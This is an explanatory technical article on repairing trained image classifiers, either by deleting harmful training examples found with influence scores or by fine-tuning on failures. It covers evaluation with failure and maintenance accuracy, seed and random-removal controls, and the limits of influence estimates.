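# Repairing a model by deleting training examples or by fine-tuning on its failures

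## The two repairs and the two accuracy scores

Model repair is the correction of systematic errors in a trained machine-learning model that already handles most inputs well. Developers repair a model when it keeps failing in the same way in use, and when building a new one would cost too much or might lose what the old one does right. Many such errors come from the training data, such as wrong labels, bad images or groups with too few examples. Developers can remove the offending examples and undo their effect on the model, or they can train the model further on the inputs it got wrong, with the correct answers. *Repairing Neural Networks by Leaving the Right Past Behind* (Tanno, Pradier and colleagues, 2022) tested both methods on image classifiers and found that training on the failures fixed more errors than removing examples did, but also broke more correct predictions. Whether that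 tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how accurate the model was to begin with and how much harm each kind of error does.

### Three repairs of a digit classifier

A program that classifies images of handwritten digits can learn to confuse 1s and 7s if the people who labelled its training images swapped some of those labels. Tanno and colleagues deliberately trained classifiers with this kind of fault by flipping labels between classes that look alike (1 and 7 among the digits, cats and dogs among photographs). The classifiers' errors on new images then fell mostly in those classes.

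The classifier is a neural network whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. The loss measures how far the network's answers are from the labels. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, using one small batch of examples at a time. Fine-tuning is further training that starts from already trained weights, usually on a smaller or different set of examples. Held-out data are examples that the developers keep out of training so that they can test the model on inputs it has not seen.

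In deletion repair, the developers first collect some 1s and 7s that the classifier got wrong. They then give every training example an influence score, an estimate of how much it helps or harms performance on those failures. A harmful example is one whose removal should improve performance on the failures, and here the harmful examples ought to be mainly the 1s and 7s with swapped labels. Removing them gives the corrected training set. The model's weights still carry the effect of the bad labels, so the developers can retrain from scratch on the corrected training set, fine-tune the existing weights on it, or change the weights directly by a calculation that approximates the result of training without the harmful examples. Tanno and colleagues avoid retraining from scratch, partly because of the computation it requires and partly because chance in the training process may produce a drastically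 different model that lacks other good properties of the old one. In all these variants, the developers use the failures only to find the harmful examples, not to train the model.

In failure fine-tuning, the developers attach the right labels to the misread 1s and 7s and continue training on those images alone. This trains directly against the error, and it works even if the cause was never in the training data. But all ten digits share the same weights, and the loss covers only a few hundred 1s and 7s, so the classifier can get worse at reading 4s without the loss rising. The swapped labels also remain in the training data, so the next full retrain on it would probably bring the confusion back.

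Combined repair uses the misread images and the corrected training set together. The classifier gets the right answers to its own mistakes, the clean examples of all ten digits keep the loss tied to what it could already do, and the swapped labels no longer pull the other way. (A developer who can see that a label is wrong might also keep the image and correct the label, which is relabelling.)

### Dividing the test set

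To judge any of these repairs, the developers first run the original classifier on a test set. The items it gets wrong form the failure set, and the items it gets right form the remaining test set. The developers then split the failure set into query failures, which the repair method may use, and held-out failures, which they keep back until the repair is finished. In their label-swapping experiments, Tanno and colleagues used half of the misclassified test images as query failures.

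The second division matters most for failure fine-tuning. Suppose the classifier trains on 200 misclassified digits and then classifies all 200 correctly. It may have learned to tell a 1 from a 7, or it may have memorised the 200 images. Its accuracy on those images would be the same either way, so it has to be tested on the held-out failures to find out which happened.

Two scores follow. Failure accuracy, F, is the share of held-out failures that the repaired model gets right. Maintenance accuracy, M, is the share of the remaining test set that it still gets right. If a is the accuracy of the original model, the accuracy of the repaired one is

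total accuracy = a·M + (1 − a)·F

The first term covers the items the model got right before the repair and still gets right, and the second covers the items it got wrong before and now gets right. The formula assumes that the held-out failures are a fair sample of the failures the model would make in use. Counting the query failures as well would inflate the score of any method that had trained on them.

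Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, have convenient names for the two kinds of change. An item that goes from right to wrong is a negative flip, and an item that goes from wrong to right is a positive flip. Negative flips make up a·(1 − M) of the test set and positive flips (1 − a)·F, so a repair raises total accuracy exactly when

(1 − a)·F > a·(1 − M)

### What a point of each score is worth

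One extra percentage point of M raises total accuracy by a points, and one extra point of F raises it by 1 − a, so a point of M is worth a/(1 − a) points of F. This ratio is 1.5 for a model that was right 60% of the time before the repair, 9 at 90%, and 99 at 99%. The more accurate the model was, the larger the share of its failures a method has to fix to make up for each point of M it loses.

Suppose the original classifier gets 900 right out of 1,000 test items that were not used in the repair. Deletion repair keeps 99% of the 900 (891) and fixes 40 of the 100 failures, for a total of 931 correct. Failure fine-tuning keeps 93% of the 900 (837) and fixes 70 failures, for a total of 907. Both beat the original. Fine-tuning's F is 30 points higher, which gains 30 items, but its M is 6 points lower, which loses 54 items because M covers nine times as many items as F. Deletion therefore gets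 24 more items right overall, although fine-tuning looks better on failure accuracy alone, at 70% against 40%.

Total accuracy counts every error equally, but users often consider some errors worse than others. In the example, deletion repair leaves 60 old failures and 9 new errors, while failure fine-tuning leaves 30 old failures and 63 new errors. If an old failure is c times as bad as a new error, the weighted total is 60c + 9 for deletion and 30c + 63 for fine-tuning, so fine-tuning does less harm when c is above 1.8. Such a ratio is plausible. Tanno and colleagues mention medical uses, where a false negative (a missed disease) is generally worse than a false positive. If the old failures are missed tumours and the new errors are false alarms, a hospital could reasonably choose fine-tuning despite its lower total accuracy.

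It could also choose fine-tuning because hard cases turn up more often in use than in the test set. With the same M and F, fine-tuning gives the higher total wherever the original model gets fewer than five in six inputs right, which might happen in a postal district with many 1s and 7s.

There is also an argument for giving M more weight than the formula does. People who work with a model learn where they can trust it, and a negative flip is an error where they had stopped checking. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) defines a "compatibility score" for model updates, which is the same quantity as maintenance accuracy, and tests its importance with a game. Paid players judged 150 objects with an AI adviser that was right 80% of the time. Accepting good advice earned 4 cents, accepting bad advice cost 16, and working out the answer without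 the adviser earned nothing. Halfway through, the adviser's accuracy rose to 85%. Where the new version made errors that the old one had not, the teams did worse than with no update at all, because the players had to relearn when to trust it. The game was designed to isolate trust, so players could not become good at the task itself, and performance steadied again after the disruption. It is therefore good evidence that new errors do extra harm, but weak evidence of how much they would do in a clinic.

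### Retraining alone moves both scores

The original model has a failure accuracy of 0% and a maintenance accuracy of 100% because the developers sorted the items by whether it answered them correctly. Since both scores start at their limits, anything that disturbs the model will raise failure accuracy and lower maintenance accuracy, even if it repairs nothing. This selection effect is easy to mistake for a successful repair with some side effects.

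The simplest way to disturb a model is to retrain it on the same data with a new random seed, the number that determines the random parts of training, such as the starting weights and the order of the batches. The new model will usually make about as many errors as the old one, but on partly different items. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) treats the outcome of training as a random variable because retraining on an identical dataset generally produces a different model.

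The disagreement between two such models is called churn. In *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021) trained the same image classifiers ten times and measured churn separately on the items a model had got right and wrong. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, 2.62% of the right answers changed from one run to another, which gives a maintenance accuracy M of 97.4%. Churn on the wrong answers was 53.82%, but that figure includes changes from one wrong class to another, so it can't be used as F. If retraining leaves total accuracy a unchanged, then F = a·(1 − M)/(1 − a), which is about 41% here.

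| Dataset and source | Original accuracy | M after an unchanged retrain | F after an unchanged retrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Bhojanapalli and colleagues | 94.0% | 97.4% | 41% |
| CIFAR-100, Bhojanapalli and colleagues | 73.3% | 88.6% | 31% |
| ImageNet, Bhojanapalli and colleagues | 76.0% | 94.1% | 19% |
| ImageNet, Yan and colleagues | 69.8% | 90.8% | 21% |

A deletion method that retrained a CIFAR-10 classifier from scratch and fixed 40% of its failures would thus have done no better on F than changing the seed. Keeping the same seed does not eliminate variation between runs. When Bhojanapalli and colleagues held the starting weights and batch order constant on graphics processors, 3.7% of predictions still differed between runs because the hardware does not repeat its arithmetic exactly.

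Text models show the same pattern. *Beat the AI* (2020) used reading-comprehension questions that people wrote and a particular model answered wrongly, so that model scored zero by construction. After retraining on its old data with new seeds, BERT, a language model of the time, gave exactly the right answer to 19.7% of the questions selected against it, and two other models reached 15.7% and 10.7% on theirs. The paper uses these scores as the baseline for later gains. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) likewise found, in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, that test sets selected against one model lower that model's score disproportionately.

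Total accuracy does not have this bias, because the whole test set does not depend on what the original model got right. In the 1,000-item example, suppose a model retrained without changes got 873 of the original's 900 correct items right, along with 27 of the 100 the original got wrong. It would still have 900 right. But total accuracy still varies by chance. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a language model to reason in Greek three times, changing only the seed, and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. That spread was larger than any of the differences between training recipes they had been trying to explain.

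### Two controls

An experiment on repair therefore needs a control in which the model is retrained by the same procedure as the repair, but on the full, uncorrected training data, preferably with several seeds. Kirouane and Petrocheilos call varying the seed "the control condition rather than an additional experiment". If a repair starts from the existing weights, its control should too, and that control will probably change the model less than retraining from scratch did in the table. For fine-tuning on failures, the nearest equivalent is the same amount of further training on ordinary examples.

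Deletion especially needs this control because its effects can be small. Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) found in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* that noise from the starting weights and the batches often obscures the effect of removing one training example. Their training sets had at most 500 images. A repair that deletes hundreds of examples at once should have a larger effect, but that effect still has to be distinguished from the same kind of noise.

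The other control is random removal, in which the developers delete the same number of training examples at random and then follow the same steps. It tests whether the choice of examples mattered. An unchanged retrain cannot test this, because training on a smaller or different sample also changes which cases the model gets wrong. Prastalo and Jablonka (2026), in *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, trained pairs of classifiers on random resamples of the same chemistry data. Across nine benchmarks, the two models in each pair differed in accuracy by 1.3 to 4.2 points on average, but they disagreed on 8.0% to 21.8% of the test molecules.

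Tanno and colleagues included random removal in their experiments, and it is still used as a comparison. *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026) scores methods for image generators by how reliably their effects can be distinguished from those of random removal. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) uses a stricter version, which removes random examples from the same class as the test item. For the digit classifier, that would mean deleting 1s and 7s at random, so that the effect of changing the number of 1s and 7s would not be mistaken for the effect of removing bad labels. The 2024 paper also limits the selection effect by using only test items that models from five different seeds all classify correctly, and it averages the results of each removal over three seeds. A study of repair could similarly include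 in the failure set only errors that persist across seeds.

Running the same test twice on an unchanged language model can produce flips. Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Gains*, gave a model the same 200 mathematics problems twice, with no training in between. When they judged each problem by one answer, the model appeared to gain 6 problems and lose 9, mainly because the way the computer groups requests slightly alters its calculations. When they judged each problem by the success rate over 128 sampled answers, only one apparent loss and no gains remained.

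## Theory: finding harmful training examples and removing their effect

To repair a model by deleting training examples, developers have to work out which examples caused its failures and what its weights would have been without them. Tanno and colleagues approach both problems by estimating how adding or removing certain training examples would change a trained model.

### The effect of deleting a set

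Their framework comes from Bayesian statistics, which treats the weights as uncertain even after training. Let D be the training set, Q the query failures with their correct answers, and θ a setting of all the weights. The posterior, p(θ | D), is a distribution over these settings, with higher probability for those that fit the training data better. Averaging the settings' predictions over the posterior gives p(Q | D), the probability of the correct answers to the query failures.

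For any subset C of the training data, Tanno and colleagues define

r(C) = log p(Q | D without C) − log p(Q | D)

r(C) is the change in the log-probability of the correct answers when the developers delete C. If deleting C made those answers jointly ten times as probable, r(C) would be log 10, or about 2.3. The ideal subset to delete is the one with the largest r(C).

Nobody could find that subset by trying every possible subset. The digit classifier in these experiments had 3,000 training images, so there are 2^3000 subsets, and each would require retraining the model. Even testing the removal of each image separately would take 3,000 retrainings.

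### Replacing the retraining with one update

Training ordinarily assumes that, for any given weights, the examples are independent of each other. The probability of the whole training set is then the probability of C times the probability of the rest, and Bayes' rule gives

p(θ | D without C) ∝ p(θ | D) / p(C | θ)

Deleting C therefore amounts to dividing its contribution out of the posterior. Write E[· | D] for an average over the posterior. Predicting the failures with the reduced posterior gives

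p(Q | D without C) = E[p(Q | θ) / p(C | θ) | D] ÷ E[1 / p(C | θ) | D]

By Bayes' rule again, p(Q | θ)·p(θ | D) equals p(Q | D)·p(θ | D, Q). The first average is therefore p(Q | D) times an average over p(θ | D, Q), the posterior of a model that has also learned the failures. Taking logarithms and subtracting log p(Q | D) leaves

r(C) = log E[1 / p(C | θ) | D, Q] − log E[1 / p(C | θ) | D]

The formula no longer contains the posterior without C. The only new posterior it needs is the one updated on the failures, which is the same for every C, so a single update replaces all the retraining. This works because if learning C makes the correct answers to Q less probable by some factor, then learning Q makes the labels in C less probable by the same factor. The developers can train the model once on the correct answers to Q and see which training examples it then predicts worse.

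There are still 2^3000 subsets to score. To avoid this, Tanno and colleagues write 1/p(C | θ) as exp(−ε·log p(C | θ)) with ε = 1, expand the result around ε = 0, and keep only the first term:

r(C) ≈ E[log p(C | θ) | D] − E[log p(C | θ) | D, Q]

The log-probability of a set of independent examples is the sum of their separate log-probabilities, so the score of a set is the sum of its members' scores. The best 500 examples to delete are therefore the 500 with the highest scores, and finding them requires computing 3,000 scores instead of 2^3000.

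The approximation adds up the examples' separate scores, so it can't represent interactions between them. Suppose the training set has two almost identical 7s, both labelled 1. Deleting one may change little, because the model can still learn the same error from the other, but deleting both may change a lot. Both images should still rank high, so the approximation probably distorts the ranking less than it distorts the predicted size of the repair.

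### The EWC-influence score

In practice a neural network has one setting of the weights and no distribution over them. Tanno and colleagues therefore replace each posterior with a single point: the original weights for p(θ | D), and a set of weights adapted to the failures for p(θ | D, Q). The influence score of a training example z becomes

score(z) = log p(z | original weights) − log p(z | weights adapted to the failures)

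Here p(z | weights) is the probability that the model gives to z's label in the training set, even if that label is wrong.

Take an image of a 7 that somebody labelled 1. The original model has learned this label and gives it a probability of 0.90. After adapting to the failures, which include 7s with correct answers, the model gives it only 0.30. The score is log 0.90 − log 0.30 = +1.10, so the image is harmful and a candidate for deletion. Now take a correctly labelled 7 whose probability rises from 0.60 to 0.80. Its score is log 0.60 − log 0.80 = −0.29, and the developers should keep it. Harmful examples have positive scores. (Appendix B.1 of the paper prints the condition the wrong way round, with harmful examples below zero, but the main text and the algorithm have it right.)

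The adapted weights have to come from a model that has learned the failures in addition to the training set, because the posterior is p(θ | D, Q). Up to a constant,

log p(θ | D, Q) = log p(Q | θ) + log p(θ | D)

Plain fine-tuning on the failures would maximise only the first term. The second term represents everything the model learned from the training data, and has no usable exact formula for a neural network. Tanno and colleagues approximate it with elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a method for teaching a network one task after another that Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues developed in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016).

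EWC treats the log-posterior as a smooth hill with its peak at the original weights θ̂, and approximates the hill by a quadratic function. (Statisticians know this as the Laplace approximation.) The steepness in each direction comes from the Fisher information matrix, written Φ here, which measures how strongly the model's predictions respond to small changes in the weights. Kirkpatrick and colleagues list three properties that make it convenient. Near a minimum it equals the second derivative of the loss, it takes only first derivatives to compute, and it never has negative curvature. The adapted weights are those that maximise

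log p(Q | θ) − (N/2)·(θ − θ̂)ᵀ Φ (θ − θ̂) − (λ/2)·‖θ − θ̂‖²

where N is the number of training examples. The first term rewards correct answers on the failures. The second penalises changes to the weights in proportion to their importance for the training data, and the third, which Tanno and colleagues set to zero in their experiments, penalises all changes equally.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to springs that tie each weight to its old value, with stiffer springs on the weights that matter more. With 3,000 training examples, moving a weight by 0.1 lowers the log-probability by 15 if the weight's entry in Φ is 1, but by only 0.15 if its entry is 0.01. In their test, a network learned to classify digits whose pixels had been shuffled in one fixed way, then in another. The network forgot the first task when there was no penalty and could not learn the second properly when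 all the springs were equally stiff, but it did well on both with EWC.

A network with a million weights has a Fisher matrix with a trillion entries, so EWC keeps only the diagonal, which has one entry per weight. This approximation ignores cases where changes to two weights offset each other.

### Finding the examples already takes a fine-tuning run

To decide which training examples to delete, the developers first have to fine-tune the model on the query failures with the correct answers. They use the fine-tuned weights to score the training set, then discard those weights and start the repair from the original ones.

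So deletion repair by this method needs the same labelled failures as failure fine-tuning, and by the time developers know which examples to delete, they already have a failure-fine-tuned model. Measuring that model's failure accuracy and maintenance accuracy before discarding it would take almost no extra work.

The scores also depend on how well the fine-tuning run went. If fine-tuning on 1s and 7s makes the model worse at recognizing 4s, a correctly labelled 4 might fall from 0.95 to 0.85 and score +0.11. That is far below the mislabelled 7's score, but Tanno and colleagues' published algorithm returns every example with a positive score, so it would return this 4 too. In their experiments they take only the highest scores, which gives some protection. The EWC penalty also helps by limiting the damage, and they stop the run early, using a tenth of the query failures to check for overfitting.

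### Influence from a single step

The older and better-known method is the influence function, which Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought from statistics into modern machine learning. They ask how the final weights would move if one training example z counted slightly more in the loss. At the minimum of the training loss, the gradient (the vector of its first derivatives) is zero. Adding a small extra weight ε to z changes the gradient by ε·∇L(z), and the weights must move until it is zero again. If H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, the movement is

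change in weights ≈ −ε·H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Deleting z corresponds to ε = −1/N. Multiplying by the gradient of the loss on a failure gives the influence of z on that failure:

influence(z) = −∇L(failure)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

A positive value again means that z is harmful. The two gradients then point in opposing directions, so a step that improves the model's answer on z worsens its answer on the failure. The inverse Hessian increases the influence of z in directions where the parameters can change with little effect on the loss on the other training examples.

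Tanno and colleagues show that their score reduces to this formula if the adaptation to the failures consists of a single step, θ̂ + γ·Φ⁻¹ ∇log p(Q | θ̂), where γ is the step size, and if the change in log p(z) comes from its gradient instead of a direct comparison. The Fisher matrix then stands in for the Hessian. (They describe the two formulas as having opposite signs, but a loss is a negative log-probability, and the two minus signs cancel.)

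The optimum of the EWC objective without its last term satisfies

θ = θ̂ + (1/N)·Φ⁻¹ ∇log p(Q | θ)

with the gradient taken at the new weights. The linear influence function takes it at the old ones and stops after one step. Tanno and colleagues conclude that EWC-influence is "arguably more accurate", and the "arguably" is needed. EWC optimises better, but it does so with a diagonal matrix. The usual ways of computing linear influence work with the product of the Hessian and a vector, and so use the whole matrix without ever storing it. Which of the two simplifications costs more is a matter for experiment.

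### Influence from the training run

Both formulas assume that training ended at or near a minimum of the loss. *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD* (Hara, Nitanda and Maehara, 2019) avoids this assumption by following the training run itself. It compares two runs of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual batch-by-batch training method. Both runs have the same starting weights and the same batches, except that the second omits z from every batch. The SGD-influence of z is the difference between the final weights of the two runs.

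Computing the exact effect of removing each training example would take one training run per example. Hara and colleagues' estimate needs only the original run, but it has to store the weights, batch and learning rate at every step. It then works backwards from the last step, using the Hessian of each batch to calculate how an early change would have affected the final model. For convex losses, which have no separate local minima, they prove a uniform bound on the error. For neural networks, they prove only a bound that can grow exponentially with the square root of the number of steps.

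SGD-influence is thus closest to the actual history of the model, and it is also by far the slowest. Tanno and colleagues timed the methods on one graphics processor, on data with swapped labels:

| Method | Digits (MNIST), seconds | Photographs (CIFAR-10), seconds |
|---|---|---|
| EWC-influence | 9.8 | 496 |
| Linear influence, gradient descent | 11.2 | 996 |
| Linear influence, stochastic approximation | 16.4 | 1,322 |
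| SGD-influence | 185 | 8,301 |

EWC-influence took about a seventeenth as long as SGD-influence on the photographs and half as long as the faster linear method. On the digits, it was only slightly faster than linear influence, and no faster when Tanno and colleagues corrupted the images instead of the labels. They timed SGD-influence using its inventors' published code and linear influence using their own version, so only the large differences in time are very informative.

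### Four ways to remove the effect

Once the developers have chosen C, they need weights that approximate p(θ | D without C). The most direct way is to retrain from scratch on the corrected training set, but this is expensive and could produce a very different model.

Fine-tuning on the corrected training set starts from the original weights and maximises log p(D without C | θ). The weights move because the gradient from C no longer offsets the gradient from the remaining examples, and no step pushes the model away from the bad labels. At the end of complete training, the gradients of all examples sum to zero, so the total gradient of the remaining examples is equal and opposite to that of C. If the network has memorised the bad labels and gives each a probability near 1, the gradient from C is almost zero. The total gradient of the remaining examples is then almost zero too, and fine-tuning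 on them may barely change the weights. Stopping the original training early, as Tanno and colleagues did, makes this less likely.

Newton-update removal calculates the change in one step. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, designed it for privacy, for cases in which people ask a company to delete their data. In the notation used here the update is

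new weights = θ̂ − γ·Φ⁻¹ ∇log p(C | θ̂)

which is a single step that lowers the probability of the labels in C, scaled by the curvature of the loss. It has the same form as the single step behind the linear influence function, with C in place of Q and the opposite sign. For a linear model with squared error, Guo and colleagues' version gives exactly the weights that retraining would, because the loss really is quadratic. For logistic regression and similar linear classifiers they prove a limit on the remaining error that shrinks as the training set grows. If the developers delete examples one after another, the worst-case error grows in proportion to their number. None of these guarantees covers a deep network trained from end to end. The step also depends on the gradient of C, so it has the same difficulty with memorised labels as fine-tuning on the corrected set.

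EWC-deletion takes many steps instead of one. It maximises

−log p(C | θ) − (N/2)·(θ − θ̂)ᵀ Φ (θ − θ̂) − (λ/2)·‖θ − θ̂‖²

This objective is the same as the one for adapting to the failures, except that −log p(C | θ) replaces log p(Q | θ). The developers add evidence to the model in the first stage and subtract evidence in the second. Newton-update removal is again the one-step version.

EWC-deletion can overshoot, making the model reject a label rather than just forget it. A model that had never seen the mislabelled 7 would still give the label 1 some probability, perhaps 0.05. The exact posterior avoids this problem because p(θ | D) contains the factor p(C | θ), and dividing by that factor cancels it. EWC-deletion replaces the posterior with a quadratic function, so the cancellation is only approximate, and nothing in the first term stops the probability at 0.05. Pushing the probability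 towards zero keeps improving the objective until the penalty outweighs the gain, so the model may learn that the image is certainly not a 1.

Tanno and colleagues therefore stop both EWC-deletion and Newton-update removal early, using accuracy on the query failures to decide when. This means the failures slightly affect the repair itself, as well as helping to identify the harmful examples. The researchers treat fine-tuning on the corrected training set as the upper bound on what the two approximations could achieve.

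### What influence estimates measure in a deep network

Koh and Liang checked their estimates against actual retraining. For a logistic regression model trained to classify digits, the predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely. For a small neural network with 2,616 weights, the correlation was 0.86, but they tested only the 100 most influential examples and retrained from the existing weights rather than from scratch.

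Later tests with less favourable conditions went worse. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, deleted single examples at random from the training sets of five networks, all trained on digits, and compared the predicted change in test loss with three kinds of outcome:

| Network | Correlation with retraining from scratch | Correlation with retraining from existing weights | Correlation with the proximal Bregman response |
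|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

Each row is based on only 20 deletions, so the individual figures in the first two columns are imprecise, but together they indicate almost no ability to predict the results of retraining.

Bae and colleagues trace the mismatch to five sources. Retraining from scratch may end near a different minimum than retraining from the existing weights. The formula includes a damping term, added to make the matrix invertible, which holds the new weights close to the old ones. Training usually stops before the minimum, so further training changes the model whether or not an example is removed. The other two sources are the errors from using only first-order terms and from inverting the matrix approximately.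 Across all their tasks, the first three accounted for most of the gap. These three arise because the formula describes something other than retraining, not because it is calculated inaccurately.

Bae and colleagues call what it does describe the proximal Bregman response. This is the set of weights that minimises

(difference from the old predictions on the training set) − ε·L(z) + (λ/2)·‖θ − θ̂‖²

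This objective makes the model worse at z while keeping its other predictions and its weights as close as possible to what they were. Replacing the first term with a quadratic function gives nearly the same objective as EWC-deletion. Influence estimates should therefore be a better guide for developers who change the existing weights directly than for those who retrain from scratch. Bae and colleagues also argue that finding mislabelled examples does not require accurately predicting the result of retraining.

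Their results are less encouraging for larger repairs, because the first-order error and the gap between the two kinds of retraining both rose sharply when they deleted a larger share of the training set. Tanno and colleagues delete the top 15% of examples in their comparison of deletion methods, rather than a single example. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025) tries to improve estimates for groups by adding up a more accurate Newton step for each example. The scores are still additive, so they leave out interactions between examples.

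In *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023) identify the main difficulty as drift between training runs on slightly different losses. They prove that the usual assumption of a convex loss is mostly unnecessary, because if the Hessian is invertible, a slightly changed loss has a stationary point, where its gradient is zero, close to the old one. But retraining may not reach that point. The upper bound on the distance between the two runs' weights grows exponentially with the accumulated learning rate. In experiments with BERT and a ResNet image classifier, the distance itself grew exponentially, even though both runs used the same batches in the same order.

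Schioppa and colleagues then reduced the weight of single training examples, continued training, and compared influence scores with the actual changes in loss after each step. For BERT, the correlation was high for the first few steps, then fell and fluctuated around zero. For the image classifier, it started lower and also fell. They conclude that influence scores predict the result of a short fine-tuning run and should not be used to predict full retraining. This is another reason to prefer small changes to the existing weights when repairing a model by deletion.

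Neither group tested EWC-influence. It replaces the single step with a full optimisation, which should reduce the first-order error. But it also starts from the trained weights and stays near them, so it probably shares the larger gaps.

Some of the poor correlation may come from the retraining rather than the estimates. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* reports that, for a small regression network, the correlation between the predicted and actual effects of deleting one example was close to zero in individual runs but rose as the researchers averaged over more seeds. The method followed the training run step by step, much as SGD-influence does, so the result shows that single deletions have a predictable average effect, but not that the simpler formulas can predict it.

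Large language models need still cruder approximations. The simplest form of TracIn, a common method, drops the curvature matrix and multiplies the two gradients directly. *First is Not Really Better Than Last* (Vitel and Chhabra, 2025) cites earlier tests in which such methods, at their default settings, did poorly at detecting harmful data. In the paper's own experiments with deliberately added label noise, gradients from the middle attention layers worked better than those from the first layers, which earlier work had recommended.

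In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested whether high-scoring examples are related to the behaviour in question. They trained pairs of small language models, one on a full set of texts and the other on the same set without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical construction or fact. Where only the first model had learned the construction or fact, they checked whether three influence methods identified the removed sentences. The top-scoring sentences were relevant on average, but many did not contain the construction or fact, and the number that did varied with the method and the size of the model. A developer who reviews the examples proposed for deletion may therefore find some with no visible fault.

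## Theory: why fine-tuning on failures harms other predictions, and what combining adds

Fine-tuning a model on its failures doesn't require finding the harmful training examples, but fine-tuning on even a few hundred corrections can worsen unrelated predictions. How much they worsen depends on what the training objective leaves out and which weights change to fit the corrections.

### An objective that covers only the failures

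In its plainest form, failure fine-tuning starts from the original weights θ̂ and maximises log p(Q | θ), the log-probability of the correct answers to the query failures. Adding a penalty on weight changes gives

log p(Q | θ) − (λ/2)·‖θ − θ̂‖²

where ‖θ − θ̂‖² is the sum of the squared changes and λ sets the strength of the penalty. This is an L2 penalty, which treats all weights alike. Tanno and colleagues use it when they compare failure fine-tuning with deletion, and credit the idea to *Modifying Memories in Transformer Models* (Zhu, Rawat and colleagues, 2020). That paper deals with changing single facts in a language model, such as who holds the marathon record, without disturbing the rest.

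Zhu and colleagues want to minimise the loss on the new facts while letting the average loss on all other facts rise only slightly. Checking the other facts at every step takes a lot of computation, so they instead limit how far the weights may move, requiring ‖θ − θ̂‖ ≤ δ. This hard limit works in much the same way as a penalty, with a smaller δ corresponding to a larger λ. In their experiments, limiting the largest change to any single weight gave more stable results than limiting the L2 distance. With no limit, changing 32 facts usually drove accuracy on the others close to zero.

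Fine-tuning on the query failures can do this much damage because they include no example that the model got right. Suppose every query failure of the digit classifier is a 1 misclassified as a 7 or a 7 misclassified as a 1. Swapping the classifier's answers on all 1s and 7s would correct all of these failures and every held-out failure of the same kind, for a failure accuracy of 100%, but it would break every 1 and 7 that the classifier used to get right. A network can come close to this by exchanging the weights that lead to those two outputs. The damage would show up only in maintenance accuracy, because the held-out failures are also all errors of the old model.

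Overfitting is a separate problem. A network with far more weights than there are failures can fit the correct answers in many ways, such as by using pen thickness or quirks of individual images. Many of these ways won't work on new digits. Collecting more failures can reduce overfitting but has no effect on the swap.

Stopping early also keeps the weights near their old values, and *A Statistical Theory of Regularization-Based Continual Learning* (2024) relates it to an L2 penalty in linear regression. But no setting of λ avoids the tradeoff. For two linear regression tasks learned in sequence, *Fixed Design Analysis of Regularization-Based Continual Learning* (2023) proves that the penalty reduces forgetting of the first task at the expense of learning the second. If the tasks are dissimilar, forgetting can be catastrophic, and the penalty only partly prevents it. *Mass-Editing Memory in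 a Transformer* (2022) reports that more edits require larger weight changes, so a λ that suits 20 failures is probably too high for 400.

### Which weights should move

At the end of training, the gradient of the old loss is close to zero, so a small change to the weights raises that loss mainly through its curvature. If weight i has curvature hᵢ and moves by dᵢ, and the weights do not interact, then

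damage ≈ ½·(h₁d₁² + h₂d₂² + …)

Suppose a model has two weights, and the old task's loss has curvature 100 in the first and 1 in the second. The gradient of log p(Q | θ) is (1, 1), so moving either weight by the same small amount helps equally with the failures. An L2 penalty of strength 10 moves each weight by 0.1. To first order, log p(Q | θ) rises by 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, and the damage to the old task is ½·(100·0.01 + 1·0.01) = 0.505. The first weight provides half of the gain and 99% of the damage.

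A Fisher-weighted penalty, as in EWC, restrains each weight in proportion to its curvature. The second weight then moves 100 times as far as the first:

| Penalty | Change to weight 1 | Change to weight 2 | Gain on failures | Damage to old task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2, strength 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.505 |
| Fisher-weighted, set to the same gain | 0.002 | 0.198 | 0.2 | 0.020 |
| Fisher-weighted, set to the same damage | 0.01 | 1 | 1.01 | 0.505 |

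The damage falls by a factor of about 25 for the same gain. Allowing the same damage instead makes the gain five times as large, if the first-order estimate still holds over such a long step.

The advantage depends on having an insensitive weight that can be changed to reduce the failures. If the failure gradient were (1, 0), the sensitive weight would have to move by 0.1 to gain 0.1 under either penalty, causing damage of 0.5. This is likely when the failures closely resemble inputs that the model gets right, as a badly written 7 resembles a 1.

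A ratio of 100 to 1 is realistic. In *Layers Matter*, Moser, Anwar and colleagues (2026) estimated the largest curvature in each layer of six pretrained image networks. It was 22 to 195 times as large in the most sensitive layer as in the least sensitive, depending on the network. In BERT the factor was about 9. The most sensitive layers in the image networks were early ones, so Moser and colleagues recommend protecting those strongly and letting later ones change.

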